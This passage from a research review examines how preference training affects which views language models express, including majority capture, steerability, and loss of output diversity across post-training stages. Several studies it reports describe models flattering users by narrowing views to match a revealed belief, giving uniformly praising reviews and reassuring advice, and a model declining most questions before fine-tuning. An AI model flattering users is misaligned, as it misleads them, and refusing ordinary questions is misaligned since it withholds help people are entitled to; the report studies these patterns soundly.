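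They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 with SFT, and also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1. Their β is the inverse of the penalty weight, so their β of 1,000 is 0.001 in this report's notation.

#### Default answers

The RLHF runs included three levels of disagreement. In one set, every label favoured the chosen side. In the others, the researchers flipped the labels on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. The next table shows the share of test questions on which the trained side's answer was the more likely one, averaged over the 12 combinations of contrast and side. It also compares the typical reward gap with the gap that would fit each split exactly:

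| Labels favouring the trained side | Trained side ahead at β = 0.2 | At β = 0.001 | Median reward gap | Gap that fits the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 92% | 0.08 to 0.50 | no finite value |
| 75% | 58% | 93% | 0.03 to 0.26 | 1.10 |
| 55% | 47% | 70% | 0.01 or less | 0.20 |

With a weak penalty, a 75/25 split had the same effect as unanimity. For every contrast, the reward model scored the majority's side higher on at least 83% of test questions. At β = 0.001, even a reward gap of 0.03 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring side by about $10^{13}$. The measured gaps were much smaller than the ideal ones, probably because each reward model trained for only six or seven steps.

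These figures count questions and don't show how the model would divide its answers to one question asked repeatedly. In the 55/45 case, where the result looks milder, the reward models scored the majority's side higher on only about two thirds of the test questions, close to the policy's 70%. The policy may therefore have been nearly certain on each question while favouring the minority's side on some of them, much like a DPO model that has memorized single labels.

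If one randomly chosen person judges each question, a reward model trained without data on who judged each pair cannot distinguish these random flips from a minority that always takes the other side. Real minorities are less uniform. They may agree with the majority about travel plans but disagree strongly about family, whereas in these experiments every question is equally contested.

The runs with a stronger penalty show the influence of the reference model. At β = 0.1, the models for four of the six contrasts ended on the side that Llama-3.1 already favoured, whichever side training had rewarded. But measurements at this setting are less reliable because the models put only 13% of their probability on the test's two answer letters.

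With DPO, by contrast, the trained side dominated at every β from 2 down to 0.05. All the labels were unanimous, so this agrees with the theory that a larger β cannot give unanimous pairs a finite best gap.

#### Following the other side on request

A model that gives the majority's answer by default could still serve a minority if it followed instructions to take the minority's view. Dierking and colleagues call this ability *steerability*. To test it, they described one side's principle in the prompt and told the model to answer by it, then did the same with the other side's principle. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions.

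Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1 declined to answer 88% of the questions. After three passes through the SFT data, it declined only 0.9% and by default gave the trained side's answer to nearly all of them. Steerability also fell under DPO, by an amount that depended on β. It stayed above 80% at β = 2, where the default had already collapsed onto one side, but dropped below 25% at β = 0.05. A model that defaults to one side can therefore sometimes still be steered to the other.

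Steerability fell much less when the model answered in its own words. Another model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 7 meant full agreement with the requested side and 4 meant balance. When the prompt asked for the side opposed by training, the average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12 after SFT. So a model that almost never chose the opposing option from a list could still argue for it. In the RLHF runs, free-text steerability fell as training went on, but a weaker penalty didn't make it fall further. The final rating was 4.31 at β = 0.1 and 5.38 at β = 0.001.

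Dierking and colleagues tested whether the models refused to take the other side or could no longer identify it. They showed a model both answers and a description of one side, and asked which answer matched. Llama-3.1's success rate on this test fell from 76% to 11% after SFT, and recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed.

The loss was largely reversible, so the models had apparently kept their knowledge of the other side. When the researchers trained the collapsed models only on recognition questions, recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the trained side remained the default on 90% of the questions. The recognition and steering prompts are worded similarly, so some of the recovery may come from practice on a closely related task. Steerability also recovered in free text, where the average rating for following either side's instructions rose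 to 6.63, above the untrained model's 6.28.

In a repeat of the experiment with political questions from Pew surveys, recognition and steerability did not always move together. The two sides were the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. SFT toward one group reduced steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then raised steerability to 66%, higher than before any fine-tuning. Each setting in these experiments was trained only once, so smaller differences may be due to chance.

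### The missing test with real groups

No experiment has yet asked real groups of people who disagree to compare responses that include a compromise, trained a language model on their choices, and counted how often it gives each response. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated their users, as did Shirali and colleagues. CDEval offers two opposing answers and no compromise, and the Pew questions in Dierking and colleagues' test reduce real opinions to two sides. Maura-Rivero and colleagues' colour experiment showed that an extra option can change the winner in a trained language model, but its voters were also simulated.

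A proper test would need several judges from each group for every comparison, and responses that include each group's favourite, a middle answer and some mediocre ones. Researchers could then train on the same judgments at several values of β, with and without the mediocre responses, and sample many responses to each prompt. They would also need to test responses that lie between two views separately from responses that contain both, because people may rank these very differently. The experiment with simulated users could not show which kind training would favour, because those users judged only length.

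## How much variety aligned models lose, and at which stage

Language models usually give less varied responses after post-training (the stages that follow pretraining), but much of the loss of variety can occur in supervised fine-tuning, before preference optimization starts. Most of the evidence comes from comparing a model's responses with one another, without any record of what different people wanted, so it can show that responses became less varied but not whether they shifted toward what the majority prefers.

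### The first comparison of SFT and RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF at a β of 0.05. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from both the SFT model and the RLHF model. They measured per-prompt variety by comparing the 16 summaries of each post and averaging the results over all the posts. They measured variety across prompts by comparing one summary from each post, which can reveal a house style, such as the same opening for every summary.

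RLHF greatly reduced variety among responses to the same prompt, in both wording and meaning. It reduced variety across prompts much less, and a measure of logical contradiction did not differ meaningfully in either comparison.

The reward model can also be used without training the SFT model further. The SFT model generates 16 summaries of a post, and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. Across posts, summaries selected this way varied in wording and meaning about as much as ordinary SFT summaries, or more. Selecting for high reward therefore doesn't by itself explain why RLHF made summaries of different posts more alike.

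A stronger KL penalty lowered both the quality of the summaries and their per-prompt variety, even though raising the penalty's weight β moves the regularized optimum closer to the more varied SFT model. The trained policies were probably some way from that optimum. In early tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF, perhaps because their measures are suited to short texts.

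Other early work questioned whether RLHF was the main cause. The LessWrong forum post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* described the effect as less clear-cut than the site's readers generally believed. It reported no known strong argument for why RLHF should narrow a model more than ordinary fine-tuning does. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn et al., 2024) separated variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

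### What the measures miss

Researchers use several measures because each can mistake something else for variety, or overlook variety that matters.

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | How many different sequences of one to five tokens the responses contain, adjusted for length | Paraphrases of a single idea count as variety |
| Embedding distance | How far apart the responses lie when another model turns each into a list of numbers representing its meaning | Different ideas can look alike because they answer the same prompt |
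| Logical contradiction | Whether a classifier judges that responses imply or contradict each other | A contradiction may be a mistake instead of a second opinion |
| Vendi score | The effective number of different responses, usually calculated from embeddings | It has the same blind spots as the embeddings |
| Number of distinct answers | How many groups of equivalent responses a sample contains | A group that appears once counts as much as one that appears 15 times |

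The Vendi score needs some care. It starts from a table of the similarities between all pairs of responses, divided by the number of responses. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of that table, which add up to 1, then

$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

Sixteen responses score 2 if they form two unrelated groups of eight and are identical within each group. If the split is 15 to 1, the score is 1.26. But 16 responses that all differ slightly, with a similarity of 0.9 between every pair, score 1.76. A score near 2 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model gives two kinds of answer.

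Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used all of these measures except the last. They point out that such measures describe the statistical spread of responses but don't show which perspectives have disappeared. A model could give many kinds of answer that all reflect one viewpoint, or a few that represent the main viewpoints fairly.

### Tracing the loss through Olmo 3

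Olmo 3's developers released the model at every stage of post-training, so Karouzos and colleagues could look for the stage where variety disappears. They tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt, usually for 500 prompts per task, and removed any written reasoning so that only the final answers counted.

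The versions belong to three lines that start from the same base model. The Think line used SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two larger models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO and RLVR. The Instruct line starts from the Think line's SFT model and adds SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, followed by its own DPO and RLVR. The six RL-Zero models come from applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO.

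The table shows how much each stage changed the average embedding distance between responses, in percent of the base model's value:

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | −38 | −23 | −5 |
| News summaries (XSum) | −80 | −6 | +6 | −37 | −44 | 0 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | −60 | −8 | +6 | −9 | −63 | −3 |
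| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 |

The Think line lost most of its variety in SFT, while the Instruct line also lost a substantial share in DPO. By the end, Think retained 38% of the base model's variety and Instruct retained 34%. On stories and contested questions, where a loss of viewpoints would matter most, SFT caused most of the loss in both lines. DPO's large average effect on Instruct comes mainly from other tasks, such as writing summaries and predicting what code will do.

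The Instruct line's 38% loss at SFT is a net figure. Its SFT started from the Think line's SFT model, which had already lost 62% of its variety, and training on broader data restored part of that. The median recovery across tasks was 40% of the lost variety.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO changed Think so little because SFT had already brought both the chosen and the rejected responses close to the model's usual answer, so DPO's gradients were small. But other models wrote many of the responses in the DPO pairs, so those responses may not have been close to Olmo's usual answer.

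The loss of variety at the DPO stage also provides little evidence about human disagreement, because a heuristic labelled most of the preference pairs and GPT models judged some of those added for Instruct.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, but they also changed little in other ways. On GSM8K, the base model's first answer was correct 56% of the time. The RL-Zero models scored between 50% and 61%, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. On story writing, they kept all of the base model's variety, but a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Stronger training might have narrowed them more, so these results are weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety when nothing has narrowed the model beforehand.

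The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety across all tasks, while one rewarded for code that passed tests kept 88%. Karouzos and colleagues infer that more specific rewards leave fewer acceptable solutions, but each type of reward was also used with different prompts, which may explain some of the difference.

### Wording that stays varied while meaning narrows

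The average embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Variety of wording often rose over the same stages. On the story task, Think's stories became more varied in phrasing but more alike in content, as its score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 and its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

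Some of the rise in wording variety may reflect better writing. A base model that repeats itself within a story scores poorly for distinct sequences even if its stories have nothing in common. Comparing models after SFT avoids part of this problem. On Reddit summaries, the task Kirk and colleagues used, DPO lowered the Instruct model's embedding distance from 0.27 to 0.20 but barely changed its score for distinct sequences, which went from 0.69 to 0.71. Preference training therefore doesn't always reduce variety in wording, although Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced both kinds of variety.

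The results for logical contradiction are harder to interpret. The score is 0 if all the responses imply one another, 1 if they are unrelated, and higher if contradictions outnumber implications. On contested questions, it was 1.09 for the base model, 1.04 for Think and 0.95 for Instruct. Think's responses still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed, although they had become much more alike in embedding distance. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected different opinions or incoherence.

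### Removing errors or narrowing correct answers

A base model's responses may vary partly because many are wrong. If training removes the wrong ones, variety falls without any loss to users. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured embedding distance twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once for all 16 responses and once for the correct ones alone. If $D_a$ is the first value and $D_c$ the second, the share of the loss that represents real narrowing is roughly

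$$\frac{D_c(\text{base})-D_c(\text{trained})}{D_a(\text{base})-D_a(\text{trained})}$$

They attribute 83% of the loss to real narrowing on IFEval, a test of following instructions such as length limits. The share is 57% to 64% on the mathematics tests, and 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval, both programming tests. These shares are approximate, and the average distances they list for the final Think model imply higher values, about 70% for mathematics and 65% for MBPP. Few HumanEval prompts contribute to the base model's score, because the comparison requires at least two correct answers to a prompt and the base model rarely solves these problems.

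The narrowing matters in practice because developers often sample several answers and choose the most common one. On GSM8K, this raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. A model that is right 93% of the time has little room to improve, so a comparison at equal accuracy is more informative. On a set of algebra problems, Think without written reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics were both right about 49% of the time. RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as varied as Think's, and choosing the most common answer raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

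### More good answers despite more repetition

A model can lose variety across all its responses without leaving users with fewer good options. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) counted only responses that met a quality standard. They gave models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families 108 open-ended programming prompts that specified the input but not what the program should do. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program met this standard if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input, and two programs counted as the same if all their results matched.

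Models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning gave more variety by this standard than SFT models did, because many more of their programs were valid. But a larger share of their valid programs were duplicates. Suppose that 10 of an SFT model's 32 programs are valid and 9 of those do different things, while 24 of a preference-trained model's 32 programs are valid and 14 of those do different things. The share of duplicates rises from 10% to 42%, but the user has five more distinct programs to choose from.

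The exact size of this advantage is uncertain because the formula that compares programs in pairs, as printed, counts a working program and a broken one as different. If 16 of 32 programs were broken and the other 16 were identical, the score would be 0.52 out of 1, although the user would have only one distinct working program.

For stories, GPT-4.1 mini judged both quality and similarity, and the formula multiplies the difference between two stories by both of their quality scores. Raising every quality score from 0.5 to 0.7 would therefore nearly double the result even if the stories were no less similar. Preference-trained models scored higher than SFT models on this adjusted measure, but without the adjustment, the judge rated their stories as much more alike than those from SFT models. Shypula and colleagues thus show that preference training can produce more acceptable responses even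 if those responses become more alike. It may make it easier to get one usable story from a few attempts but harder to find an unusual one.

### Comparing models with people and with one another

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 leading models with human writers on prompts that have many good answers, and found the models' answers much less varied. Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. Shypula and colleagues found the opposite when they took quality into account, so the effect of size depends partly on whether poor responses count.

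NoveltyBench measures variety by sorting a model's responses into groups of equivalent answers. The sorting is based on 1,100 pairs of responses that the benchmark's creators labelled by hand, according to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025). The benchmark's quality measure assumes that a user asks for another response with a fixed probability each time. If that probability is 0.8, the user sees five responses on average, and a fourth paraphrase of the same joke adds little.

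Aligned models favour certain answers even when asked to choose at random. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10,000 times to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and a job. More than 10% of the characters were called Astrid. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion, and Karouzos and colleagues cite it as evidence that base models produce more varied output.

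Models from different companies can also give similar responses. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered each request 50 times. In 79% of model-request pairs, the average embedding similarity between the model's own responses was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 for DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which both used phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a collection of phone cases.

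The causes of this similarity are unclear. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the companies may share sources of data or train on text generated by each other's models. They didn't compare each model with earlier versions of itself, so their results cannot show how much preference training contributed.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these similarity figures need a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues used a reference point of 0.1 to 0.2, the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, and noted that this is not a matched comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the new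 baseline does not account for all of the apparent repetition. Neither paper measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be.

The critique also revisits the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, the responses had seemed to form two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new responses from 15 more recent models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and had Claude Fable 5 label each comparison. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses and a weaver in 13.6%. Sculptors and pickpockets were more common than weavers, and there were more than 30 other comparisons.

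The responses had one dominant mode and many rare alternatives. Much of the variety came from five models that often listed several metaphors. Of the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so this result overstates how much models repeat themselves in general.

### Causes besides the training objective

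#### Narrow training data

A model that learns from one or two teachers may adopt their habits even if SFT works perfectly. The Olmo 3 results fit this explanation, since adding SFT on a broader set of sources restored some variety. But the two lines also differed in their starting points and kinds of examples. A cleaner test would train copies of one base model on the same prompts and vary only the number of teachers.

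Some of the missing answers remain in the base model. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) rewrote base-model responses and included them in new DPO training of three small chat models. The number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench rose by 134%, 33% and 44%. DPO can therefore increase variety when the preference pairs favour it.

Training data can also narrow as training proceeds. In online DPO, the current policy writes the responses for the next round of pairs, so once it mostly produces a few names, those names make up most of its new training data. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO reduced the variety of the characters their models invented more than DPO on a fixed dataset did. The reward in this task checked only whether the output was correctly formatted, so it did not favour any name over another.

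#### Chat templates and written reasoning

Chat models normally receive a prompt inside a template, with fixed markers that separate the user's message from the reply. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) attributes a loss of diversity to these templates. Comparisons between a base model and a chat model often change the template along with the weights, so some of the loss measured at SFT may come from the template.

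To test another part of the format, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without first writing out their reasoning. Their figures suggest that this restored some variety in summaries, although they conclude that it never did. On Reddit posts, the final model's embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. It also rose sharply on both sets of news articles. But the summaries became much worse. On Reddit posts, a judge preferred them to the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%. On the other 12 tasks, removing the reasoning changed the final model's embedding distance by less than 0.06.

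#### Sampling temperature

Temperature controls how predictable sampling is. A temperature of $T$ raises the odds between two possible tokens to the power of $1/T$, so at 0.6, odds of 9 to 1 become about 39 to 1. A low temperature can therefore make a model's output look narrower than the distribution it learned.

The Olmo 3 comparison used a temperature of 0.6 throughout, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1. Using 0.6 lowered the base model's embedding distance by 11% on average, far less than the 62% lost in Think's SFT stage. Karouzos and colleagues checked this only for the base model, so the result doesn't show how much variety the trained models would regain at a higher temperature. The models in *Artificial Hivemind* produced very similar responses even at a temperature of 1. When Lanchantin and colleagues raised the temperature further to get more varied characters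 from Llama, the quality of the characters fell sharply.

#### A taste for typical text

Raters' liking for familiar text, which *Verbalized Sampling* calls typicality bias, affects the policy through the reward. Suppose the reward is a response's real merit, $r_0(y)$, plus a bonus of $\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for text that the reference model finds likely. The regularized optimum then becomes

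$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_0(y)/\beta}$$

If two jokes are equally good and the reference model produces them 60% and 40% of the time, unbiased training preserves that split. With α = 0.1, the more typical joke's share rises to 69% at β = 0.1 and to 99% at β = 0.01.

Typicality bias cannot explain every loss of variety. Nobody compares responses during SFT, where the Think line lost most of its variety, and an automatic checker doesn't score familiar solutions higher. The bias should matter most for creative requests in pipelines that rely on human comparisons. The Olmo 3 study doesn't isolate that case, because its DPO pairs came from models and heuristics. Testing the bias's effect there would require training twice on the same responses, once with human choices and once after adjusting those choices for how typical each response is.

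## Whose views aligned models express

Researchers test whose views a model has kept by comparing its answers with what people think or want, and the results vary. On multiple-choice survey questions, an early model trained on human feedback gave near-certain answers that matched the most common views of liberals and moderates. Newer models writing freely about politics often present more than one view but lean to one side, and when they give personal advice, they reassure almost everyone.

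### Survey questions

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls. They recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter, left out the option to refuse, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. They then compared the resulting distributions with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups.

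Their measure uses the order of the answers, so "a fair amount" is closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" is. If a question has $N$ answers, numbered in order, the match is

$$1-\frac{W(D_{\text{model}},D_{\text{people}})}{N-1}$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability along the scale that turns one distribution into the other. Identical distributions score 1.

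This measure penalizes certainty. If a group splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, a model that always gives the majority's answer scores 0.6, while one that picks yes or no with equal probability scores 0.9. The measure can also fail to distinguish a model that adopts one side's view from one that takes a position in between. Suppose half of all people choose the first of four answers and half choose the last. A model that always gives the first answer and one that always gives a middle answer both score 0.5.

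| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (after RLHF) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The RLHF model matched every political group less well than the base model did, though its match with liberals fell least. On most questions it put more than 99% of its probability on one answer. Santurkar and colleagues therefore compared it with a version of each group's distribution sharpened towards the group's most common view. The model came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates, and its approval rate for Joe Biden was about 99%. This looks like majority capture within those groups, not within the whole country. On religion, however, the model was closer to conservatives. The companies' descriptions of the two models were incomplete, so the models may also differ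 in more than their feedback training.

### Asking one model to answer as many people

It would matter less that a model nearly always gives the same answer by default if it could represent different people on request. Santurkar and colleagues told models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups, such as Republicans. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to those of the group named in the prompt, but they still matched some groups much better than others.

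Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, found a similar limit on less political subjects. They studied five pairs of open models with 7 billion parameters, each with an "aligned" and a "non-aligned" version. Each model named the colour it associated with each of 199 words, answering as 150 simulated people who each responded twice. If people have different associations, two people's answers should differ more than one person's two answers. Human participants scored 15.82 on a measure of this gap, and no model came close. Alignment lowered the score by only about 0.5 on average, so most of the shortfall has some other cause.

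In a second task, the models judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. From these judgments, Murthy and colleagues estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of each animal or politician. For people, the probability was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. Alignment lowered the models' probability by about 8 percentage points, and only a few non-aligned models reached the human level. The models generally showed no more variety about politicians than about animals.

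Describing a person in the prompt increased diversity less than adding unrelated or scrambled sentences did. The extra variety may therefore be noise rather than different viewpoints.

### Opinions and values across countries

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with people in seven countries on 245 survey questions. Every training procedure tested increased the models' agreement with US opinion relative to their agreement with opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria. Agreement with US opinion changed little relative to agreement with opinion in Brazil, Germany and Australia. These results are relative, so they don't show whether agreement with Americans rose or agreement with the others fell.

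People's opinions don't always predict what they want a chatbot to write. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured these preferences directly, with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday prompt, participants chose among an ordinary Llama response, two prepared responses that expressed opposite values, and a prepared balanced response. The main analysis used two contrasts from research on the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression.

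Each participant's score on a contrast was the average of their choices, from 0 to 1, with a balanced response counting as 0.5. Scores in every country centred roughly on 0.5 but varied widely. The English responses of 21 models fell almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Zhang and colleagues found that only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both contrasts, even though that count includes people with much stronger leanings than any model.

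The models therefore matched neither a majority nor the balanced centre. However, a score near 0.5 doesn't prove that someone likes balanced answers, because a person who chooses a religious response to one prompt and a secular response to another gets the same average. The models' lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented responses in Hindi.

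### One answer with several views, or several different answers

A model must choose one answer to a survey question, but it can present several in free text. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, sampled five answers to each of 434 controversial questions from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 classified each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no, and its answers to the same question often conflicted. The chat model mostly presented both sides, and its answers were much more consistent across samples.

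The chat model's answers were also about 11 times as long. On 50 other open-ended questions, most of what appeared only in the base model's answers was unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that training moved variety from across samples into single answers. Someone who asks once sees more views than they would have before training, but everyone who asks gets much the same answer, so comparing samples shows a collapse. Giving both sides is not always a virtue, as with one of the controversial questions, whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark.

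*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how many views a single response covers, using 60 questions, eight models and 1,208 American participants. Participants wrote their own view, rated how well each model's response represented it, and voted on other people's statements. The researchers used the votes to sort participants into opinion groups. On gun control, for example, they found six views, and about 61% of participants supported the most common one, that laws should be stricter. A response counts as covering a group's view if the group's average rating is at least 4 out of 5.

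| Responses | Share of views covered | Share weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| One view per question (the largest, for the weighted score) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| All eight models' responses combined | 0.69 | 0.77 |

If the models always satisfied only the largest group, they would score 0.17 and 0.52. They actually covered more than twice as many views, but those views belonged to slightly fewer people. The models often failed to satisfy the largest group, so this is not majority capture. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest one reason for these failures may be that ratings vary more within large groups, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. The combined score shows that different models' answers cover different views, so someone who asks only one model misses some of them.

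Covering many views is also different from seeming neutral. On 15 political questions, models that covered more views tended to be the ones people in an earlier study had judged more slanted. The correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was only −0.41 across seven models, which could easily be chance. Still, a vague centrist answer can seem neutral while representing few people's views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* warns that a model can also appear more pluralistic by adding positions that nobody supports, so coverage scores need a check that people actually hold the views.

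The range of views in a model's answer can also depend on the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compared models' answers with claims from real online discussions and found that the answers covered fewer views once the user had revealed a belief. A model that flatters its user in this way favours different views for different users, rather than a fixed majority view or a fixed compromise.

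### Whether people accept balanced answers

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on how people judge both-sides answers. They collected 200 prompts from Reddit on 20 controversial US issues and generated default answers from five models. They also had GPT 5.4 argue for each side and write a balanced answer, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. Each of 7,434 Americans stated a position on four issues and rated one answer per issue, without knowing which model had written it.

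The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree" with the statement "I approve of this AI response":

| Answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
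| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

People on both sides rated the balanced answer only about 0.06 below one that argued for their own side. The defaults of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama leaned liberal, but conservatives rated them well above an openly liberal answer. These defaults therefore look more like a compromise that leans liberal than like the views of one side. Grok's default was even-handed on average, but it leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others, and both sides liked it less than the balanced answer.

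These ratings also show that it can matter a lot whether training uses ratings or comparisons. A one-sided answer would have higher average approval than the balanced one only if its side made up more than about 78% of the population. With pooled comparisons, a 60% majority can be enough, as in the earlier example in which A beat the compromise, C. The study can't show whether people would rank these answers the same way, because each participant saw only one answer per issue.

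Acceptance also varied by issue. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the balanced answer than for one on their side. On cutting police funding, liberals' approval was 14 points lower. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people who objected to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin."

Strong dislike of balanced answers was rare, however. Averaged over seven rating questions, 4% of the ratings of balanced answers were at or below 0.25, compared with 7% for defaults and 14% for one-sided answers. Participants praised balanced answers less often than defaults for being clear and concise, and criticized them more often for false balance. So some readers find such answers bland or evasive, but most of these American participants accepted them.

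### Praise and reassurance

Models can also favour a tone instead of a political side. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) compared models' book reviews with ten human Goodreads reviews for each of 742 books. A classifier labelled each review positive or negative. The ten human reviews were all positive for 2.8% of the books. The model's reviews were all positive for 5.9% of the books with the Llama 2 base model, 44.7% with Vicuna (a version trained with SFT), 82.1% with Llama 2 Chat, and 100% with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

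The classifier's errors probably make the human figure too low, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference. At the 91% accuracy it had on a standard test, it would mislabel at least one of ten positive reviews about 60% of the time. The results also don't fit majority capture, because GPT-4 praised even the books that had mostly negative human reviews. In a similar test on programming problems, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet gave solutions that were more alike than people's, but also more often correct and more efficient, so narrowing had clear benefits there.

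When giving personal advice, aligned models default to reassurance. For *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) collected 1,280 situations from Reddit, along with replies that the site's users had favoured. They sorted replies into five approaches. The "Healer" comforts people while supporting their own judgment, the "Stoic" challenges them constructively, and the "Technician" gives practical help. The "Enabler" comforts without supporting good judgment, and the "Doomer" is harsh without offering a way forward.

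Healer replies made up 46.2% of the human advice and between 91.3% and 99.8% of the advice from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. This resembles collapse onto the most common approach, since the models used it in almost every situation, while people varied their approach to suit the situation. Drawing more samples helped little in Olmo 3 Instruct, a smaller model. When a situation called for a constructive challenge, at least one of six samples provided it only 7.9% of the time.

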